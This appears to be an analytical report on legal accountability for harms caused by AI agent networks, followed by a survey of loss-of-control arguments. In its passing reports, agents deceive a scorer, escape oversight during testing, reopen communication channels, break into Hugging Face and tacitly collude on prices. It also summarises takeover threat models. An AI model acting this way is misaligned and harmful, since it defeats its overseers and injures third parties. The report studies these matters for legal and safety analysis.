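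Proponents of legal personhood for networks take their main precedent from maritime law. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Courts can therefore arrest the ship itself and, if the owner does not settle the claim, sell it to pay the victims. Courts can do this without believing that the ship is conscious. The law can also grant personhood to protect a thing, as with the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 because of its importance to local Māori.

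Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. They propose letting a court seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software. The agent would first need a stable address, such as a register entry or a cryptographic identity, so that the court could find the right agent.

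List reaches a similar position from a different starting point. He would give AI systems legal rights only if doing so served beings that matter for their own sake, especially humans. In 2021 he suspected that granting such rights would not serve them while AI had limited autonomy, but he thought this could change.

### Argentina's companies without people

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is trying to put a version of this idea into law. Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026) reports that his government sent Congress a bill in late May, and that the writer Yuval Noah Harari warned against it. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that the bill would replace a 1972 companies law. Debate then stalled, and *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that a Senate committee took the bill up again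 in August.

The bill would create a "non-human corporation", run by AI agents or robots, that could sign contracts and hold assets. It could have human shareholders but would not need any. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) looks at the most autonomous version, which records its structure on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. Even this version needs a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature and, when it is formed, a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations.

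The bill does less than make a network responsible for its actions. It gives legal standing to a registered company that uses AI, whether that company runs one agent or a thousand. Its supporters also have a different aim from Leibo and colleagues, who start with a victim who has nobody to sue. Milei wants to attract business, and in September he promised AI companies "limited liability" during a visit to New York, according to the Chilean newspaper El Mostrador (2026).

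### A defendant with money

The best practical reason for giving a network legal standing is that victims could claim compensation from it. Suppose the carrier and the shops register their shared booking system as a legal person, and each of its 20,000 bookings a year adds 50p to a fund. The fund would collect £10,000 a year, enough to cover a £10,000 loss at the hospital. The hospital could claim the money without proving which shop's request caused the loss. A second hospital with a claim that year would get nothing unless the system also had insurance. An insurer would then have its own reason to demand an exception for medical supplies.

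List would have regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself, or a legal representative who takes over its responsibility, is fit to be held responsible. They could also require assets or insurance to pay for any harm.

But the hospital could get its money without making the network a legal person, under a rule that made the carrier pay whether or not it was at fault. List suggests such a rule for AI systems that cannot be responsible themselves. Legal standing for the network is most useful when the network has no owner or nobody can find the owner.

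### Nothing to punish

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can hold an autonomous weapon responsible, because nobody can punish a machine. List similarly notes that a court can strip a corporation of its assets, and asks what it could do to an AI system. Leibo and colleagues' answer is to seize money or software, which works well for compensation but less well for other purposes of punishment.

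A fine deters a company mainly because shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs. A network without human members has nobody in that position. Its agents might still respond to a threat, but not necessarily by behaving better. For example, OpenAI's agents reacted to the threat of a strict scorer by trying to deceive it.

Arresting software is also harder than arresting a ship, because a copy of the agent may keep running on a server in another country. And a court order against software that cannot make moral judgements would not establish whether anyone had wronged the hospital.

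### Changing membership

Anyone suing a network also has to identify what they are suing. *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency* (Variengien, 2026) points out that "an AI" can mean a trained model, one running copy of it, or a persona that several models share, and suggests thinking of AI instances that act together as an organisation. This helps because organisations survive changes of staff, so a company can still owe a debt after everyone who incurred it has left.

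A company remains the same defendant when its employees change because its register entry, name and bank account stay the same. A booking system could have all three, but the OpenAI network had none. Only some of the agents on its message board joined the attack. If the defendant were everyone on the board, it would include at least one agent that refused to take part. If it were only the attackers, a court would first have to identify them, which giving the network legal standing was supposed to make unnecessary.

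Registration therefore suits networks that someone sets up deliberately, and those usually have an owner whom a victim can already sue. It does little about networks that form without anyone's permission. A court could allow claims against an unregistered network, as it can against an unregistered ship, but only if there is something to seize.

### A shield for owners

Critics of legal standing worry most that it would protect the people behind the machines. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for what their machines did. *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (Pessarini, 2026) reports a similar objection to Argentina's bill from experts, who say it would make the country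 a "laboratory of artificial impunity."

List replies that making a corporation a legal person does not excuse its directors, and that the people who design, authorise or operate an AI system would likewise still answer for their part. He compares the system's designers to parents, who help shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison suits the ownerless agent better than the OpenAI network, because the network's operator launched tens of thousands of copies of an agent, set their tasks and kept the power to switch them off.

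His reply also concerns blame more than money. Under limited liability, an owner can lose what they put into a company but usually keeps the rest of their wealth. If an AI-run company holds £10,000 and causes £1 million of damage, its victims may be left £990,000 short, even if the owner has already taken out large profits. Ordinary companies can leave victims short too, but AI could make it cheaper to run hundreds of thinly funded companies at once. Argentina's human promoter would be a partial safeguard, but the promoter's unlimited liability applies to obligations at formation, so it may not help someone the company harms years later.

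Minimum assets, compulsory insurance and continuing liability for owners would weaken the owners' liability shield, but they would also remove some of the freedom that makes the plan attractive to business. These measures would work best when one company's agents cause the harm. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody has the power to settle disputes between platforms. If each platform became a legal person, someone harmed by agents on several platforms would have several defendants with money to pay damages, but each could blame the others.

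## How the law assigns outcomes to people and companies

Courts already have rules for defendants who blame one another, developed for drivers, factories and employers. They cannot apply these rules directly to an AI agent, because an agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued. Every claim must therefore connect the agent's actions to a person or company. The victim can do this in several ways, each requiring different proof. Most of the recent disputes have been in the United States, but many other countries have similar rules.

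### Negligence

A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that somebody was careless. The California Legislature's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI, lists the elements of negligence under California law: the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused an injury that led to a loss. To establish causation, the breach must be an actual cause of the injury, and the injury must be a foreseeable result.

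In the analysis's example, a company sells navigation software for driverless cars but skips some recommended tests to save money. At an unmarked road closure, a car accelerates and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian has to prove only that a careful company would have tested the software near roadworks and that the accident would not have happened without the fault. They do not have to prove how the software reached its decision.

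Other companies' agents make each of these steps harder. In the hospital's case, a shop can argue that it owed no duty to a hospital it had never heard of. The carrier can argue that it took reasonable care, because it could test its agent on sample requests but not against every agent a shop might use. With four shops, no single request passes the but-for test, so the court would need one of the other tests for joint causes. Each defendant can also argue that the others' agents were independent causes that broke the link between its conduct and the loss.

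Foreseeability is a problem even with a single agent. *AB 316 (Krell)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) warns that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers cannot foresee, which may leave courts struggling. But courts usually ask only whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, much as Thompson does when he judges blame.

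The hospital may have a simpler claim for breach of contract. If the carrier promised a delivery and did not make it, the hospital does not have to prove carelessness or identify the responsible agent. But transport contracts often cap what a carrier pays for delay, and many of the people a network harms have no contract with anyone in it.

### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a California judge who argued for this rule in 1944 on the grounds that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. The paper adds that no US jurisdiction has adopted strict liability specifically for AI products. A defendant might also argue that an agent is not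 a product, because the leading American summary of product law concerns tangible goods, as *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out.

Courts have a doctrine for products built from several companies' parts, but it assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance, so it is hard to apply to agents that choose one another. Suppose a travel company's agent picks a payment agent while booking a trip, and the payment agent picks a third company's agent to convert the currency. Srinivasan asks whether the first agent's developer would count as the assembler of this product despite never having chosen the other agents.

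There may also be no defect. The pricing agents that learned not to undercut one another were each doing what their owners had bought them to do.

### Vicarious liability

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The victim has to prove that the employee committed the wrong and that it fell within the job. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares. The total, 64%, was above the state's 60% threshold, so the victim could collect all the damages from the employer.

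Applying this rule to AI agents requires an analogy because, unlike an employee, an AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong. Nguyen and colleagues give a practical reason for the analogy. If a company were liable for its staff but not for its AI agents, it could reduce its liability by replacing people with software.

Employers are usually not liable when an employee goes off on a "frolic", for example when a delivery driver takes the van to another town to see a friend. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, fits agents into existing law according to how people worked with them:

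- **The agent was a tool:** courts would apply the ordinary rules on product defects and warnings.
- **A person and an agent planned together:** courts would borrow from the law on independent contractors, professional malpractice and careless advice.
- **The agent drifted away from its task:** courts would use the rules on employees' frolics, along with strict product liability.

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face looks like drift. OpenAI could argue that the agents had abandoned their assignment, as the driver did. But the victim of a driver on a frolic can sue the driver instead, whereas Hugging Face would have nobody to sue because an agent is not a person. Adding product liability is meant to deal with such cases. Yao proposes that courts use the log of the interaction to find when an agent left its authorised task.

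Delegation between companies weakens the employer analogy further. A business that hires an independent contractor is normally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. If a shop's agent hands a job to another company's agent, the shop can argue that it hired a contractor, and it may not know about the handover.

Mukherjee and Chang describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches several others that copy large amounts of protected material. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the user, the deployer and the developer could all escape liability, and that networks turn such gaps into an "accountability chasm". However, their example depends partly on copyright law, in which direct liability requires a deliberate act of copying. Someone suing for negligence would not have to prove such an act. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine the agents' goals,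 predictions and safety features as evidence of what the people behind them intended and foresaw, and how much care they took.

They also describe a Roman precedent in which an enslaved person could run a business with a fund that the master provided. The master owed creditors the full amount for business done on his orders, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund. A similar cap for AI agents would limit their owners' risk, but it would also reward owners for giving vague instructions.

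### Joint and several liability

When several defendants are liable, the court also has to decide how much the victim can collect from each. Under several liability, a defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any one defendant, which then has to recover the others' shares from them. In Nguyen and colleagues' example of joint and several liability, a victim loses $100,000. The victim and one defendant are each 1% at fault, and a second defendant is 98% at fault. The victim bears $1,000 of the loss but can collect the remaining $99,000 from the first defendant.

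For the hospital, suppose the court puts 40% of the fault on the carrier and 15% on each of four shops. The loss is £10,000, and two of the shops have no money.

| Rule | Hospital collects | Most the carrier can owe the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | £7,000 | £4,000 |
| Several liability, with the missing shares redistributed in proportion to fault | £10,000 | about £5,700 |
| Joint and several liability | £10,000 | £10,000 |
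| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with more than 50% of the fault | £7,000 | £4,000 |

Thresholds like the one in the last row are common in the United States, but they work poorly for large networks because the more companies take part, the less likely any one company's share is to exceed 50%. California instead makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, while each pays only its own share for pain and suffering.

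Joint and several liability protects victims when a defendant has disappeared or gone bankrupt. It can be harsh on a small company with a minor role, and it does not help a victim who cannot show that at least one defendant was at fault.

### Where jurors put the agent's share

Jurors may want to blame the agent even though it cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. Of the 190 whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 69 gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the deployer.

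The AI's share of the blame often did not all go to the deployer. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. Scaling up everyone else's share in proportion could explain part of this, but in 26 of 95 judgements the victim or user gained more than proportional scaling would give them. One participant had put 10% of the fault on the victim and 15% on the AI, and later raised the victim's share to 25%. On a loss of $100,000, that would cut the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

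These participants answered alone and online, while real jurors deliberate together. Each case also involved only one AI system, and jurors would have many more systems to blame in a network. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would help when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay, but not when they shift it to the victim, whose share of the blame still reduces the award.

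### The defence that California abolished

A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars certain defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused a harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

Under the next paragraph of the law, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A victim who relies on negligence still has to prove every element of it. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and careful design. The final wording largely addresses that objection.

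California's law bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI agent acted on its own, but the law's effect is modest. The state legislature's analysis acknowledges that nobody had yet tested this defence in court. A company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. That argument overlaps heavily with the barred one, and judges will have to separate them.

TechNet's other objection, that the bill does not explain how courts should handle several parties, is harder to answer. Srinivasan makes a similar complaint about chains of agents from different companies. Suppose the hospital sues the carrier over its scheduling agent. The carrier cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but it can blame the shops. The wording on comparative fault helps the hospital a little because it refers to persons and entities. The carrier would have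 to show that a shop was at fault, and could not just assign a share of the fault to the shop's software.

### When programs make contracts

Agents also make deals, and a court may have to decide whether the agents' owners must honour them. The leading case on automated trading is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place most of the buy and sell offers on it. On 13 April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program. The program lost access to outside prices, and few buy and sell offers remained on the exchange.

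Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might not be able to repay the ether, a cryptocurrency, they had borrowed, so it automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available. The best offer came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few offers to calculate one from. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

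Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a mistake by one side can undo a contract if it concerns a fundamental term and the other side knew about it. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening, so the majority looked to the knowledge of the person who had programmed B2C2's software. They could do this because the program was deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same input, so its price reflected a decision the programmer had made earlier.

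The judges asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of that mistake. They did not require him to have predicted this particular accident, and they also counted anything that he or the person running the program learned before the trades. They found no such knowledge. They also found no right to cancel in Quoine's terms, which described completed orders as irreversible, and held Quoine liable for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on discovering the trades.

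Three companies or customers had positions that depended on programs nobody was watching, but the court still reached a clear answer because all of them had agreed to trade this way. An owner whose agent makes a foolish deal should therefore expect to be bound by it. The court's approach works less well for agents built on language models, which can respond differently to the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose state of mind should count in such cases.

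Suppose a wholesaler lists kettles at £2 each instead of £20. A shop's agent notes in its reasoning that the price is probably a typing error, and buys 500. Nobody programmed the agent to exploit errors, and nobody at the shop read the note. If only people's knowledge counts, the shop may keep the kettles, although a human buyer who had written the same note would probably have to return them. A court could treat the agent's reasoning as the shop's own knowledge, but then a company might prefer agents that record less of their reasoning.

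### Prices that nobody agreed on

Agents pose a more basic problem for competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies only to agreements, so it doesn't cover a company that watches a competitor's prices and decides by itself not to undercut them.

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this rule to pricing software in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. Las Vegas hotels had each bought the same company's product. Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on algorithmic pricing* (2025) reports that the court upheld the dismissal of the case because competitors do not break the law merely by adopting similar tools separately. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* describes courts grappling with a related question, whether it is enough to allege that each company knew the others were using the tool.

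A shared supplier can still connect competitors. Hovenkamp, in *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, describes "hub and spoke" cartels, in which each member makes an agreement with a central manager and the members never talk to one another. He argues that software could be the manager, since the Sherman Act does not specify who has to do the agreeing. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department wants companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* warns businesses that autonomous pricing agents will not protect them from criminal liability.

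That warning assumes somebody has committed an offence. In the simulations by Fish and colleagues, the sellers' agents had no shared supplier and sent each other no messages. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) reports that there is no consensus on whether existing law covers such cases. Suppose two shops' agents each settle on £30 for a kettle that would cost £25 under competition, and the shops together sell 10,000, so customers overpay by £50,000. There may be a case if both shops sent confidential sales figures to one software supplier, but there may be none if their agents only read each other's websites, even though the customers know which companies overcharged them.

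New rules have not clearly closed this gap. Since January 2026, California has prohibited companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to limit competition. Brumfield's *California trains its sights on algorithmic collusion* notes that some lawyers think this mostly restates existing law, although the state also banned coercion involving such algorithms. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* objects that the state has targeted only explicit collusion.

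*Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, reports that the European Commission adopted guidelines in September under which shared pricing algorithms can support a finding of collective dominance. Firms are collectively dominant when they jointly hold a dominant position, which they can do without a formal agreement. But the guidelines concern conduct that shuts out competitors, so they may be of little use against firms that only charge too much.

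### New rules in Europe and the United States

European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products that companies put on the market after that date and explicitly covers software, including AI. A victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

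Two of its provisions matter especially for networks. First, when judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A developer could therefore find it hard to argue that its agent was safe until it interacted with another company's agent, at least if such interactions were predictable. Second, companies that are liable for the same damage are liable jointly and severally.

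The hospital still could not claim under the directive, because only individual people can, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury and damage to private property. A patient hurt because the supplies were missing might have a claim if the scheduling agent was defective. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove but withdrew it in 2025, so each country's own law still governs negligence.

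The EU's AI Act instead places duties on the providers and deployers of AI systems. Regulators can fine those who neglect these duties, but the Act does not create a general right to compensation. It is taking effect in stages, with the main duties for high-risk systems due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Srinivasan points out that when an agent calls on another provider's tool during a task, responsibility spreads across several companies, none of which can see the whole chain. A victim could use a breach of the Act as evidence of carelessness, but would first have to find out which company had committed it.

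The United States has no comparable federal law. In December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. The act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would cover many of the cases in which OpenAI might argue that a model was on a "frolic", meaning that it acted outside the scope of its assigned work. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

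### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains allegations that no court has ruled on.

The state is bringing a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own policies. The state also claims public nuisance, which means interfering with a right that a whole community shares. It argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

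Both claims concern OpenAI's own decisions about its models, its test environment and its monitoring, so the state does not have to prove which of about 700 agents did what. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, had removed their safeguards, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

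The agents' misuse of the package store in June partly supports this. OpenAI could argue that it responded reasonably by switching to a clean copy of the store, and that the earlier misuse did not make an attack on another company likely. The state could reply that the agents found a way to communicate again within about a day.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that it also alleges the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. How strongly the difference would support the claim that OpenAI misled people depends on what counted as an incident and whether OpenAI had presented its list as complete. The important figure for foreseeability is how many of the incidents happened before the attack.

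Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return any money it improperly obtained and surrender any profits from the violations. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both defendants liable, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count far more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement separately. Complying with the orders could still cost the company much more than the penalties.

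OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's lawsuit seems to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other labs have the same problem, that may affect what a court considers reasonable care, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public.

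California and OpenAI also disagree about whether the company has explained itself. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Even when a single owner holds nearly all the records, getting a full account can require a court.

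Hugging Face would need to bring its own claim to recover its losses, which are not the lawsuit's main concern. Florida's June lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT shows what a broader case can include. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, and it also names the company's chief executive (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

### Duties set in advance

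Regulators can also set out in advance what companies should do, which makes a later breach easier to prove. In January 2026, Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Srinivasan describes as the first government framework aimed specifically at such systems. Its voluntary recommendations to organisations include limiting what their agents can access and making people meaningfully accountable for them.

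A common way to assign outcomes to people is to name a human owner for each agent. SmarterArticles (2026), in *The Moral Crumple Zone*, describes a survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group in which 72% of 29 experts agreed that governance that treats agents as autonomous decision-makers will fail. The article based on the survey recommended naming a person who is accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it.

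The first recommendation is much easier to follow than the second, and Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone applies here. A company may name an employee as the agent's owner even though that person did not design the agent, cannot inspect it and has little power to stop it. When the agent causes harm, that employee is on record as responsible. Amit Shah, one of the experts, said that calling agents autonomous allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Naming an owner can also launder blame, by moving it from the company to a junior employee.

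Interviews with 16 American workers, which SmarterArticles also describes, show how this can happen. In some workplaces, an AI system made decisions such as refusing a loan, and an employee had to explain them to the customer. One finance worker said that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark." The sample was small, and the researchers chose contrasting cases, so the interviews do not show how common the problem is. The interviews also concerned single decision-support systems, and in a network, a named owner would know even less about why an agent had acted.

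The remedy is to name as owner someone who has the power to control the agent. An owner who can pause an agent, narrow its permissions and refuse to launch it has a fair chance of preventing harm, and should have to explain a failure to do so. The company should still pay for the damage. SmarterArticles mentions a similar Harvard proposal, which borrows medieval English distinctions between dogs, foxes and wolves to place liability on whoever actually controls the agent.

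When several companies are involved, each owner controls only their own agents. Naming every owner would help the hospital by giving it a person to call at the carrier and at each shop, but none of these people could have stopped the others' agents.

### One owner and several

When one company owns all the agents, it has few ways to avoid liability. A court can judge the company's testing and monitoring without deciding which agent did what, and in California the company cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defense. A victim may still go without compensation if the company took reasonable care and strict liability does not apply, or if the company is bankrupt, but neither problem is specific to AI.

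When the agents have several owners, a victim with a good claim may still not know whom to sue, may be unable to prove how each company contributed, and may collect only part of the loss. Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose between joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the agent that organised the work is mainly responsible. The presumption suits a delegation chain, where the victim can start with the developer of the agent at the top. In the hospital's case, no shop's agent directed another and the carrier's agent only received their requests, so the presumption does not fit. Joint and several liability would help the victim more, provided that a court found at least one company at fault.

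Companies can settle some of this by contract. Nguyen and colleagues note that a developer and a deployer can agree on how to share the cost if an AI system malfunctions. The carrier could require every shop that books through it to contribute to losses like the hospital's. Two retailers whose agents only watch each other's prices have no such contract. They could break competition law by agreeing on how their agents should set prices, though they had not broken it before.

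## What accountability gaps show about loss of control

A court can decide who pays for a harm without deciding whether anyone could have stopped the agents in time, or could stop them next time. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some researchers fear that agent networks could cause it on a scale that endangers everyone. One argument is that many small decisions to delegate could together lead to loss of control. Another is that a network could become far more capable than any of the models that developers test. A third is that the Hugging Face break-in is an early sign that agents could take over the company that runs them.

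An accountability gap does not by itself prove that people have lost control of AI agents. When a hit-and-run driver escapes, nobody is held accountable for the injury, but people have not lost control of cars.

### Decisions that nobody owns

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They first ask whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, they call the problem "diffusion of responsibility". If so, they ask whether the group expected a large impact, whether it expected harm, and whether it intended harm.

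Their real example of diffusion is the flash crash of 2010, which people were able to reverse. Their hypothetical example is a program that predicts who is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to reject job applicants, and the police use it to choose whom to investigate. Some of the people it flags cannot find work and turn to theft, which leads to more arrests and makes the predictions look accurate. Each user has a reason to consult the program, but nobody chose to create this cycle.

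In a longer story, which Critch and Russell call the production web, the same thing happens to everyone:

1. Companies adopt AI managers because they help.
2. Competition rewards companies that hand over more decisions and that trade with other automated companies, which respond faster.
3. People cannot agree on when to slow down.
4. Automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing eventually supply one another. They no longer need human workers or customers, so nothing in their business gives them a reason to protect people, who by then rely on their goods.

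OpenAI was a single accountable owner, so the break-in was not a case of diffusion of responsibility. It fits better under harms that were bigger than expected, where Critch and Russell put laboratory leaks. If California proves that the company foresaw the danger and carried on, the break-in would be closer to what they call "willful indifference".

### When replacing one company changes nothing

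Critch had told the production-web story earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. It hardly matters who is in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

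The story ends the same way whether companies automate their managers or their engineers first, and whether automated companies bypass the banks or the banks automate themselves, because competition pushes companies in the same direction in each version. Shutting down one reckless company would therefore achieve little if a rival took over its customers. Critch wants developers to make individual agents safer and also wants to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

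Other researchers objected that the story assumes the individual agents are already failing their owners. They argued that an AI chief executive that wanted what its board wanted would warn the board before doing something the board would regret, and that a fully automated company could still spend its profits on people. Critch replied that the board itself would tell the AI to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board might wish the others would stop giving this instruction, but the boards might be unable to reach an agreement.

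Much therefore depends on how expensive it is to keep people involved. Suppose two carriers start out the same size. One has no human review and grows by 10% a year, while the other reviews its agents' decisions and grows by 8%. After 20 years the first has 59% of their combined business, so customers and legislators have had plenty of time to respond. If review cuts the second carrier's growth to 2%, the first has 82% after the same period. A law that required both to review decisions would remove the first carrier's advantage, but in another version of Critch's story, the automated companies move to countries with looser rules.

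### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well today, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
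3. AI will take over many of these roles, because companies and governments that use it will outcompete those that do not.
4. As the need for people falls, so does their influence.
5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people permanently lose the ability to steer society.

The second step has some historical support. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. For the fifth step, Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which used its money to influence laws and public attitudes. They also describe how a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. For example, if AI takes most jobs, a government-paid income would support people but also make them rely on a government that no longer depends on them.

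People could gradually lose control without any agent rebelling, even if someone were accountable for each decision to automate. The hospital's managers could answer for replacing their booking clerks, the carrier for replacing its dispatchers, and a minister for automating the benefits office. Each might have a good explanation, but nobody would have to explain the combined effect. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or defining event behind it. A court would have trouble with such a harm because there would be no defendant and no date on which the harm occurred.

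The third step is a forecast, and there is still little evidence for it. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite a journalist's findings that US unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues' argument leaves out resistance. They describe many feedback loops that make the process worse, but none that would slow it. People have gone on strike, formed movements and changed governments when a technology threatened them. Jedlička expects the same with AI, possibly including serious conflict before the most advanced systems arrive.

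This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But the timing of that resistance matters. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Dispatchers who strike while the carrier still needs them may win a rule that a person must approve every cancelled medical delivery, but ten years later there may be no dispatchers to strike.

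### A capable network of weaker agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, is concerned with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety work assumes that AGI will first appear as a single system that its developer can test. The paper argues that it could instead appear as a "patchwork":

1. Individual agents have gaps in their abilities, but different agents have different skills and tools.
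2. A specialised agent is often cheaper than the most powerful general one, so companies will keep using many kinds.
3. Shared communication standards make it easy for agents to find one another and pass on work.
4. A network could therefore reach general ability before any single agent in it does.
5. Developers who test one model at a time could miss this.

For example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trend, and a fourth assigns these tasks and writes the report. None of them could have produced the report alone. The network might also hire people for narrow jobs while agents set the goals. It might become generally capable so gradually that nobody could say when this happened.

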